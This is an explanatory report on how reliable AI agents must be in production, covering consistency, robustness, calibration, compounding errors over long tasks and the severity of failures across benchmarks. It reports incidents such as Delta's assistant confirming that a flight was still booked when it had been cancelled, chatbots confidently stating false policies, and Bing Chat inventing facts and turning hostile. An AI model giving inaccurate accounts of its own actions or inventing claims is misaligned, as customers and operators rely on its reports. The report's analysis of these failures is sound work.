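# How reliable AI agents must be in production, and why their severe errors are often confident ones

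## What reliability means for an agent that acts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools and changing files, records or other systems. Its reliability is roughly how far people can depend on it to do that work correctly every time, and how much harm follows when it does not. Companies already use agents to modify code, manage databases and serve customers. A customer-service agent that can issue refunds is a convenient example because it spends real money and must follow a written policy.

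Suppose an airline runs such an agent, and a customer asks it for a refund. The agent asks for a booking reference, looks up the reservation, checks it against the refund policy, pays a refund and confirms the payment in the chat. A run is one such attempt, from the instruction to the final state of the airline's records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rules an airline might set for an agent like this: verify the caller's identity before opening an account, get explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and pass any refund above $500 to a supervisor.

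A run fails if it ends in a wrong result or breaks a stated constraint, so a run that ends in the right result can still fail. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, the agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nobody is harmed, but the run still fails because anyone who guessed the reference could have changed the booking. The failure rate is the share of runs that fail. It is meaningful only for a named set of tasks and conditions, because an agent that rarely fails on simple cancellations may fail often on itineraries with several airlines.

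Severity is how much harm a failure does, in money or on a stated scale. Operators also assign actions a consequence level in advance, based on the worst harm that a failure could plausibly do and whether anyone could undo it. Looking up a reservation has a low consequence level, while cancelling a ticket that the airline cannot restore at the old price has a much higher one, even when the agent does it correctly.

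Confidence is the probability of success that the agent states, or that somebody estimates from its outputs or internal states. Its usefulness depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the runs to which it gives 80% confidence succeed. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successful runs above failed ones. An agent that gives every refund 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which refunds to check. A confident error is a failure to which the agent gave confidence above a stated cutoff, such as 0.8. Controls that rely on the agent's low confidence to flag failures miss these errors.

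### Why an average success rate does not settle whether an agent may work alone

Developers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known correct outcomes, and report the share it completes. τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues use, resembles the refund desk. A simulated customer makes a request, the agent works on an airline's or a shop's database, and the run succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. The percentage of successful runs is a fair measure of capability, but an airline that wants to remove staff from the process needs to know more.

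One of them is whether the agent gives the same answer twice. It might correctly approve a refund on three of five identical requests and wrongly deny it on the other two, for an average of 60%. A second agent could also average 60% by always handling the same three-fifths of request types correctly and always failing on the rest. The airline could work with the second agent by finding the types that fail and sending them to staff. Running each request several times distinguishes the two agents. Researchers write pass^k for the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k runs, and pass@k for the probability of at least one success. A customer gets only one run, and a high pass@5 doesn't mean that run is likely to succeed.

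Repeating a task does not expose every error. If the policy document in the agent's database is last year's version, five runs will all give the same wrong answer. This is a common-cause error, which repeated runs or several models share because they rely on the same false premise or lack the same knowledge.

The average also gives every failure the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that would look equal in a benchmark table because both complete 80% of their tasks. The first occasionally misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, and a user corrects it in seconds. The second permanently deletes shared documents twice and once overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild.

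An average also doesn't show whether anything warned of the failure. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket after his grandmother's death and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow retroactive claims for the discount. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held it liable and, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes coding software, told a developer that subscriptions were newly limited to one device, which was also false. Both statements read like company policy, and nothing in them suggested that the reader should check.

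Those two systems only gave out information, but a more recent case involves one that could also act. According to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a passenger asked Delta's Concierge, an assistant in the airline's app, to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep the return. The assistant confirmed that the return remained booked, but the refund record listed both flights and showed all 32,400 of her miles going back to her account. Delta's reservations staff reportedly could not restore the trip, and a new one-way ticket would have cost nearly twice as much. This is one passenger's account, with no statement from Delta. The blog guesses that the confirmation described what the customer had wanted and that the system had not checked what the booking software did. It adds that human agents make the same mistake one at a time,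 while a faulty automated process can repeat it across thousands of reservations.

None of these three accounts includes a measured probability, and an agent that writes an assured sentence might still give itself a low confidence score if asked. The cases are therefore evidence that harmful failures can occur without warning, but experiments are needed to measure how often severe errors come with high confidence.

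In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) call mean task success on its own the least informative form of evidence, because it doesn't show what path the agent took, how much use the figure is based on, whether failures depend on one another, or how severe they are.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University propose replacing the single average with a profile. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and found four concerns that recur under different names.

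Consistency means that the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. This covers the outcome, the actions it takes to reach that outcome, and the cost.

An agent is robust if its performance holds up when conditions change slightly, such as when a tool times out, the flight database returns dates in a new format, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

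Predictability is whether the agent's confidence gives usable warning of failure. Calibration and discrimination both belong here.

In this scheme, safety means only how often the agent breaks its constraints and how bad the violations are. It does not cover whether the system has acceptable values.

The Princeton group deliberately leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a respectable average. The other dimensions also need careful interpretation. High consistency helps an agent that handles refunds but is a defect in a brainstorming tool, and an agent that wrongly refused every refund would be perfectly consistent. The profile shows where two agents with the same accuracy differ. It also lets researchers track reliability separately from accuracy, and across 15 models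 the group found that reliability had improved much more slowly.

Pan and colleagues adopt the four dimensions and add two for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Governability is whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time. Recoverability mattered a good deal to the Delta passenger, who would have lost only a few minutes to the same error if the airline had been able to restore her ticket.

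### What a reliability claim must contain

Rabanser and colleagues summarise the classical engineering definition of reliability as the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time in stated conditions. "The refund agent is 99% reliable" does not meet that standard, because nobody could say what would prove it wrong. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, hold that a claim about an AI system is valid only when it comes with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence.

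The definition of failure has to cover policy violations, unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy as well as wrong outcomes. It also has to specify how to count cases where the agent declines to act. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent stops or hands the case to a person because the available information does not support a conclusion. Otherwise, an agent that passed a doubtful refund to a supervisor would score worse than one that guessed and was sometimes lucky. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer that follows from unsound reasoning as a failure of reasoning. This is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model can produce a fluent chain of reasoning after the fact. For a refund agent, the log of tool calls and the final records are more reliable evidence.

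The operating conditions include the intended users, the kinds of request, the tools that the agent relies on and the changes that the operator expects. Pan and colleagues also include adversarial conditions, while Rabanser and colleagues consider only natural variation and incidental faults. This report uses the narrower sense and covers ordinary failures at legitimate tasks, such as paying the wrong amount when an honest customer asks for a refund. Deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page for the agent to read, require different methods. The distinction is a little blurred in practice. The Princeton group's τ-bench tests require the agent not to bend policy for a customer who pleads, threatens to complain or falsely claims authority, and real refund desks meet such customers every day.

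Evidence means tests before deployment plus monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It holds only while conditions stay materially the same. When the operator changes the model, the prompt, the refund policy or a tool, the affected parts need testing again.

Pan and colleagues give each part of such a claim for self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A failure is a disengagement, meaning that the car leaves autonomous mode, which is much less serious than a crash. The conditions are public-road testing by four companies, and the evidence is the reports that the state requires, along with the miles driven. Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements and Zoox's had 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles against Waymo's 0.083. For an agent, the equivalent of miles would be runs, hours of work or tool calls, but published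 incidents rarely come with any such figure. The Delta story, for instance, doesn't include the number of cancellations Concierge had handled correctly that week, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition currently applies to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may receive requests that no designer listed, and its environment keeps changing. They propose measuring behaviour now while working out the formal definitions. Pan and colleagues want operators to have the written case before giving the system more autonomy. These positions differ less than they seem to for a refund agent, because the airline can limit the tools, the request types and the sums, then describe what remains possible. The doubt about the classical definition applies more strongly to a general assistant that browses the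 open web.

### Assisted and autonomous use

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. In assisted use, a person does. For example, the agent drafts a refund and an employee releases the money. In autonomous use, the agent's output is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, which are far from perfectly reliable, to the fact that programmers review their suggestions. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable for autonomous use.

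The protection that review provides depends on the catch rate, which is the share of an agent's errors that a reviewer or an automatic check stops before they take effect. If the airline's agent fails on 10% of refunds and employees catch eight errors in ten, 2% of refunds still go out wrong. If employees have stopped reading and catch only one in ten, 9% go out wrong, and the airline is in effect using the agent autonomously.

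One agent can also work in both ways. Under the $500 rule, it acts alone on small refunds and needs a supervisor for large ones, which ties its autonomy to the consequence level. The rule limits the damage from any single run, but not the total from repeated errors. A thousand wrong refunds of $499 would cost the airline almost half a million dollars without any of them reaching a supervisor.

### The objection that capability is enough

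An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and it can correctly report full confidence in every run. One could therefore argue that separate measures of reliability are unnecessary, and that developers should concentrate on making models more capable because reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic but reply that it holds only at perfect accuracy, and current models are still far from that on realistic agent tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to the airline. One may fail on a fixed set of requests, which staff can identify and keep away from it, while the other fails on a different set each time. An agent can also do well on its benchmark but badly when customers phrase their requests differently.

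The Princeton group also expects imperfect accuracy to persist because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This part of the reply is less convincing. It may be true of benchmarks, but a new test doesn't make the work at a refund desk harder, and an agent could come close to perfect on a fixed, narrow job. The objection would then have some force, though how much depends on the number of runs and on what the remaining failures do. At 99.9% accuracy, an agent that handles a million requests a year still fails on a thousand of them, and the accuracy figure doesn't show whether those failures are small overpayments or cancelled flights home.

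## How small error rates become failures over long tasks and repeated use

An agent may need five or six tool calls to pay a refund and hundreds to reconcile a month of an airline's accounts. If one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, a long run is far more likely to fail than any single step in it. In the simplest model, each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, so the probability that all n steps succeed is p^n.

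An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes about 61% of its 50-step runs (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). To complete 99% of them, it would need to succeed at about 99.98% of steps (the fiftieth root of 0.99). That allows roughly one error in 5,000 steps instead of one in 100.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
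| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 98% |

When failures are rare, the chance of at least one failure during a task is roughly the failure rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. For example, fifty steps with a 0.02% failure rate each give about a 1% chance of failure. If an operator gives an agent tasks ten times as long, the failure rate per step must be about ten times lower to keep the overall chance of failure the same.

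### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

In this calculation every error is fatal, but agents repair some of their errors. For example, the refund agent might omit a digit from a booking reference, get an error message from the booking system, and correct the reference. If the agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing 50 steps successfully rises from 61% to 95%. To reach 99%, it would have to repair about 98% of its errors.

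An error can be repaired only if something reveals it. If the agent opens the reservation of another passenger with the same surname, it gets a valid record back. It may then read the fare correctly, apply the right policy and calculate the right sum, but for the wrong passenger.

The number of steps isn't fixed either. Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models took many more actions on hard tasks than on easy ones. Some of the extra actions may be mistakes or dead ends, but others may be checks. A refund agent that rereads the reservation after paying makes the run safer, even though the extra step lowers the success rate predicted by p^n.

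Some errors also make later errors more likely. An agent that misreads a question may follow the wrong search strategy for the rest of the run, and each new page it reads takes it further from the question. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as a case of instability over long sessions, invented facts and stuck to false claims after users corrected it. It also became hostile in extended conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting their length. The limit suggests that Microsoft saw length as part of the problem, but it doesn't show the failure rate for each additional turn. In the simple model, if the failure rate per step rises evenly from 1% to 3% over 50 steps, the chance of success falls to about 36%.

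When errors cluster, fewer runs fail at the same average error rate. If wrong steps always came in blocks of ten, an agent could get 1% of all its steps wrong and still complete about 95% of its 50-step runs without an error, because the errors would be concentrated in a few runs. The average step error rate is therefore not enough to determine how often runs fail. The formula shows how demanding long tasks are, but an actual agent's failure rate has to be measured on complete runs.

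### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Probabilities also multiply when an agent repeats a task. If its runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the agent succeeds in all k runs with probability p^k and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging these probabilities over all the tasks in a benchmark gives pass^k and pass@k, respectively.

Outcome consistency summarises how often an agent's runs of the same task agree. For each task, researchers calculate (2p − 1)^2, where p is the agent's success rate, then average the results over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

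Two agents with the same 80% accuracy can score very differently on these measures. One might always solve the same 80% of tasks and always fail the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | Same 80% of tasks every time | 80% chance at every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

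The first agent is easier to deploy if staff can recognise the tasks it fails, but only the second gains from repetition. If the second agent works out each refund five times and the airline follows the majority, the result will be right about 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help the first agent, because on the tasks it fails it would return the same wrong answer five times. Repetition helps only if the agent pays no refund until the vote is complete.

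Real agents fall between these two cases. When Sierra released its benchmark τ-bench in June 2024, agents based on models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than half the tasks, and they solved only about 25% eight times in a row. An agent with a 50% chance at every task would succeed eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time, so most of the repeated successes must have come from tasks the agents could do reliably.

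In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the data company Toloka tested 18 models on routine business tasks in real software environments. GPT-5.5 had the best pass^5, the rate of solving a task on all five attempts, at 52%. Sonnet 4.6 reached 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33%. The benchmark is Toloka's own and its tasks are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check how typical they are. With a pass^5 of 52%, an agent's average success rate could be as low as 52%, if it always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest, or as high as 88%, if it has an equal chance at every task. An operator therefore needs both numbers to tell whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them.

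### How Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models

The Princeton study is broader because it measures accuracy, consistency and robustness on the same tasks. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. For customer service, Rabanser and colleagues used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. For general assistance, they used GAIA, 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest six or more. People typically answer over 90% of GAIA's questions correctly.

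The protocol called for five runs of each task under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, to zero, so that the model always picked the most likely word. Runs still differed because rounding varies slightly with the order of operations and with what else a server is processing. These tiny differences can change a word, which can lead an agent to use a different tool. Operators who use a higher temperature because it improves accuracy may see more variation than the researchers did.

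The researchers then tested the agents under changed conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In one version, a question about the population of France's capital became a request for the capital "where eiffel tower is". In other runs, a program made tool calls fail, or changed the names of data fields and the format of dates and times. Robustness to each change is accuracy under that change divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers also recorded the agents' confidence and the severity of their violations for the other parts of the study's reliability profile.

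The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is an average of three scores, for outcomes, actions and use of resources.

### Higher accuracy, smaller gains in reliability

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, average accuracy over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA over two years of model releases.

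Part of that contrast comes from the scale. An agent that nearly always fails can still score well on consistency, and on robustness too, because rephrasing a question makes little difference if the agent couldn't answer it anyway. The weakest agent therefore scores 0.69 on reliability rather than near zero. Measured as the distance from a perfect score, the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 for the weakest agent to 0.13 for the strongest, or by 58%, while the shortfall in accuracy drops by 76%. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw ranges suggest.

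On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has 79.5% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench, but 62.8% and 0.61 on GAIA. One possible explanation, according to the study, is that a customer-service task offers a limited set of tools and a fairly narrow route to the right result, while the open web offers many plausible routes and an agent may take a different one each time. The study also notes that the benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how the tests worked.

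GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.60. With five runs per task, this means two randomly chosen runs of the same question have different outcomes about a quarter of the time. The 15 agents on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA score between 0.58 and 0.84, and at 0.84 two runs have different outcomes about a tenth of the time. An airline would still have a serious problem if one customer in ten would have received a different decision on another attempt.

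An agent can be consistent without being accurate. Claude 3 Haiku, an early and inexpensive model, shares the top outcome-consistency score on GAIA, 0.84, but answers only 12.9% of the questions correctly, so most of its consistency comes from failing the same questions each time. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page also lists an outcome consistency of 0.76 on τ-bench, with 20.5% accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem. Small models may also be more consistent partly because they repeatedly fail tasks beyond their ability.

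Accuracy and consistency can rise together, as they did in Google's models. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52.5% of GAIA right with an outcome consistency of 0.73, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 76.2% right with a consistency of 0.83. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 82.1% between the two models, and consistency rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Some of the gain in consistency is arithmetic, since an agent that fails less often has fewer chances to produce different outcomes on the same task, but operators still benefit from it.

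Across repeated runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. The study scores the first by comparing how often each action occurs in two runs, and the second by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81 for kinds of action and 0.61 for order. Order doesn't matter in many tasks. For example, a programmer may write tests before or after the code. But a refund run can fail because of order alone, since an agent that pays before verifying the customer's identity breaks the rule even if it takes all the right actions.

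The amount of work also varied. GPT-5.5's resource consistency on GAIA was 0.61, which corresponds to a typical spread of about half the average in measures such as cost and time. An operator can tolerate that variation more easily in a monthly bill than in a service that must answer within a minute.

Outcome consistency is higher in these figures than in the study's first version. The original formula contained a statistical mistake that gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. Princeton explains that four readers noticed the mistake, and that a task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36. The new formula describes only the runs that took place and does not estimate what more runs would show, so unsteady agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. The agent with an 80% chance of success at every task has a true consistency of 0.36, but a test with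 five runs per task would give it 0.49 on average.

The samples are also small. With 26 tasks in τ-bench, each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, so the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 80.8% doesn't establish which model is better. The published τ-bench percentages appear to come from three runs per task, although the paper describes five. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives 60.3% accuracy, which matches 47 successes in 78 runs (three per task) but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task). Differences of a point or two affect the ranking of the leading models, but not the broad finding that agents get inconsistent results when they repeat a task.

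### Rephrased requests and broken tools

In robustness tests on GAIA, rephrasing the question surprisingly hurt accuracy more than tool failures or changed data formats did. When tools failed, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, and when data formats changed, all 15 kept at least 91%. When questions were rephrased, the agents kept between 66% and 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69%, falling from 46.7% correct to about 32%, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%, falling from 79% to about 70%.

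Even on τ-bench, where requests are harder to misunderstand, GPT-5.2 lost about 13% of its accuracy when requests were rephrased and none when tools failed. So an airline that tests its agent only with neatly written requests will tend to overestimate how well it will serve customers typing on their phones at the airport.

The rephrasing test relied on another language model to reword the instructions without changing their meaning, which it didn't always do. In one example in the paper, a customer who "would like to depart after 11 AM" becomes one who wants nothing earlier. That example uses a different rewriting style from the hurried one behind the main results, but it shows that some of the lost accuracy could come from changes in the instructions' meaning.

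The near-perfect scores for tool failures warrant more caution. The program made 20% of tool calls fail at first, but retried each failed call up to three times before passing the failure on to the agent. The chance of recovery was 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. About one failure in ten remained after all three retries, so the agent encountered a failure on roughly 2% of its calls. It would encounter at least one in about a third of runs with 20 calls.

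Nine in ten of those faults were also easy to recognise, such as a timeout, a refused connection or a message that the server was overloaded. The other tenth, about 0.2% of all calls, were incomplete, garbled or empty responses, which an agent might mistake for a real answer. For example, if a flight search returns an empty list because the database is down, the agent may tell the customer that no flights are available. The study shows that current agents cope with occasional, clearly marked failures, but it hardly tests whether they notice when a tool fails silently. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only some of what happens in deployment, and they mention changes to databases and tool interfaces as conditions still to test.

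### Time horizons and the half-life model

Neither benchmark directly measures how success declines as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, has tried to measure this, mostly with software tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, so a task can count as two hours long even if the agent finishes it in ten minutes. For each model, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve falls to 80%.

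In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the paper's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

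A 50% horizon is useful for tracking progress, but few operators would let an agent act alone on work that it gets wrong half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to estimate the length of task an agent can do at higher success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human. The chance of success then follows the same p^n formula, with minutes in place of steps, and halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount.

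If H is the 50% horizon, the agent's probability of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/H). The longest task on which it reaches a success rate q is therefore H × log(1/q) / log 2. This length is about a third of the 50% horizon for 80% success, about a seventieth for 99%, and about a seven-hundredth for 99.9%.

| Success required | Share of the 50% horizon | With a horizon of 4 h 49 min | With a horizon of 16 h |
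|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 h 49 min | 16 h |
| 80% | 0.32 | 93 min | 5 h 9 min |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 min | 14 min |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 25 s | 83 s |

On these assumptions, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two days of work is 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute and a half. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires tasks about ten times shorter.

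METR's own estimates only partly support the 80% row. Ord based his argument on METR's first study, from March 2025, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes for the latter, which is reasonably close. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original estimate in November 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. The half-life model predicts 93 minutes at 80%, more than three times as long. METR's range for the 50% horizon was very wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, but even the bottom of that range would give a prediction of 35 minutes.

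The discrepancy likely arises because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. Some short tasks contain something the agent cannot do, which lowers its 80% horizon, while some long tasks consist of work it does very well, which keeps its 50% horizon up. A constant failure rate describes an agent with the same chance of success at every task of a given length. METR's result looks more like a mixture of that agent and one that always succeeds or always fails on the same tasks. An operator therefore can't make an agent reliable just by giving it shorter tasks, because its reliability also depends on what those tasks involve.

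The 99% and 99.9% rows are extrapolations and depend heavily on the shape of the curve. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve that passes through Opus 4.5's two horizons gives 99% success on tasks of about seven seconds, compared with four minutes under the half-life model. Measuring 99% success would take hundreds of tasks of similar length, because the agent would be expected to fail only one in a hundred. Even a few wrongly graded tasks would distort the result. Ord left open whether a constant failure rate holds outside METR's tasks. The half-life model gives a reasonable sense of how quickly the permissible task length shrinks as the required success rate rises, but the airline should not use it to set a time limit for its refund agent.

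### Failures at 10,000 runs a day

At high volume, even a small failure rate produces failures that have to be dealt with every day. If an airline's agent handles 10,000 requests a day and failures are independent, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Failure rate | Failures per day | Failures per year | Chance of a day without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 365,000 | practically none |
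| 1% | 100 | 36,500 | practically none |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3,650 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 365 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | about 37 | 90% |

At 10,000 runs a day, an agent that gets 99.98% of its steps right, and so completes 99% of its 50-step runs, would fail 100 times a day. To fail only once a day, it could make only one unrepaired error in about 500,000 steps. A failure rate of 20%, roughly that of the best agents on τ-bench, would mean 2,000 failures a day. A real airline might see fewer, because its customers may ask for much simpler things than the benchmark does.

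The failures in the table cause different problems depending on whether they are independent. If they are independent and average 100 a day, the airline will usually see between 80 and 120, and it can hire enough staff to deal with them. Failures with a common cause don't stay within a predictable range like this. Suppose the airline changes its refund rule for one type of ticket but forgets to update the document that the agent reads, and 5% of requests involve that ticket. The agent will get up to 500 more requests wrong each day, all in the same way, until somebody notices. If that takes a week, the airline will have up to 3,500 wrong decisions to find and correct, even though the agent may have failed on only 0.01% of requests the week before.

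## How severe the errors are, and what turns an error into serious harm

An agent that fails 100 times a day may cost an airline a few hundred dollars or put it out of business, depending on how severe the failures are. Engineers combine frequency and severity by defining risk as the probability of failure multiplied by the expected severity, which is the average harm across failed runs.

Suppose agent A fails on 10% of an airline's refunds, and each failure costs $10 to fix. The airline loses an average of $1 per refund (0.10 × $10). Agent B fails on 1% of refunds, but one in 100 of its failures costs $100,000, perhaps because it cancels every booking on a flight instead of one passenger's. That happens once in 10,000 refunds. These rare failures alone cost the airline an average of $10 per refund (0.01 × 0.01 × $100,000), ten times what it loses with agent A, even though agent B fails a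 tenth as often.

### Why tests tend to miss the most expensive failures

The severity of Agent B's failures is heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm but the rare severe ones account for most of the total harm. Severe failures cost an average of $10 per refund. If ordinary failures cost $10 each, they add only about 10 cents to that average.

An average like this is hard to measure. If the airline tests agent B on 1,000 refunds, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no $100,000 failure (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). In that case, it would estimate the loss at about 10 cents per refund and prefer agent B to agent A. If one such failure occurred, the estimate would be about $100, so no test of this size can give a figure near the true $10. The airline would need about 30,000 test refunds for a 95% chance of seeing the severe failure at least once. In production, at 10,000 refunds a day, it would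 see one such failure a day on average.

Expected loss also doesn't measure how badly a single failure would hurt a company. A large airline could absorb a $100,000 mistake, but the same mistake might put a small travel agency with the same expected loss out of business.

Pan and colleagues make the general observation that heavy-tailed severity is common among agents, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Researchers have to grade errors, not just count them, to find out how severity is distributed.

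### How severity differs between equally accurate models

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026), an independent researcher, tested 21 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that others can run them. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions in eight subjects, including law, history and finance, at five levels of difficulty. A language model wrote the questions, and the hardest include traps meant to get models to confidently invent answers. Wang graded the answers for severity of error on a scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps.

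| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct and complete | |
| 1 | A detail is wrong but the answer is essentially right | A wrong middle name |
| 2 | A wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on | The wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | The answer rests on a wrong central claim | The wrong law in reply to a legal question |
| 4 | The model invents much of the answer and expresses no doubt | A court case that never happened |

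Two other language models scored each answer, and a third broke the tie when their scores were more than a point apart. Wang then borrowed a formula from seismology, the Gutenberg–Richter relation, which describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get stronger:

log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b·m

Here N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a reflects the total number of errors, and b is the slope. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. If b is smaller, they become rarer more slowly, so the tail is heavier. Wang estimates b as 0.434 / (m̄ − m_min + 0.25), where m_min is the lowest severity included in the fit and m̄ is the average severity of the errors at or above it.

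The slope matters for risk because it determines how quickly errors become rarer as they become more expensive. Suppose each extra point of severity made an error ten times as expensive. With a b of 1, each level of severity would contribute equally to the total loss. With a b of 0.655, each level would contribute about 2.2 times as much as the level one point below it, and the worst errors would dominate. With a b of 1.122, each level would contribute only about three-quarters as much as the one below it.

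Wang treats two models as equally accurate if their error rates differ by less than five percentage points. Of the 210 possible pairs, 85 were equally accurate but had slopes whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. That count uses what Wang calls human-consensus scores. With scores from the model judges alone, it drops to 31. The lower count is safer to rely on, because three human raters graded only 519 answers from 15 of the models, and Wang does not clearly explain how their ratings became scores for all 21.

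The paper's leading example is less convincing than the overall count. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got about 59% of the questions wrong, with slopes of 0.655 and 1.122 respectively. Given its lower slope, DeepSeek-V3.2 should make many more severe errors, but in Wang's own counts, from a subset of 4,000 questions, it doesn't.

| Model | Error rate | Errors scored 3 or more, per million answers | Errors scored 3.5 or more, per million answers |
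|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 4,261 | 501 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 4,260 | 752 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 3,252 | 250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 9,750 | 500 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 34.4% | 17,766 | 5,076 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.7% | 62,742 | 22,205 |

The mismatch probably comes from the severity cutoff, m_min, which Wang chooses separately for each model to get the best fit. For the full benchmark, it is 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so DeepSeek's slope describes all of its errors, while Ministral's describes only its worst. When Wang sets the cutoff at 0.5 for Ministral-14B as well, its slope falls from 1.122 to 0.534.

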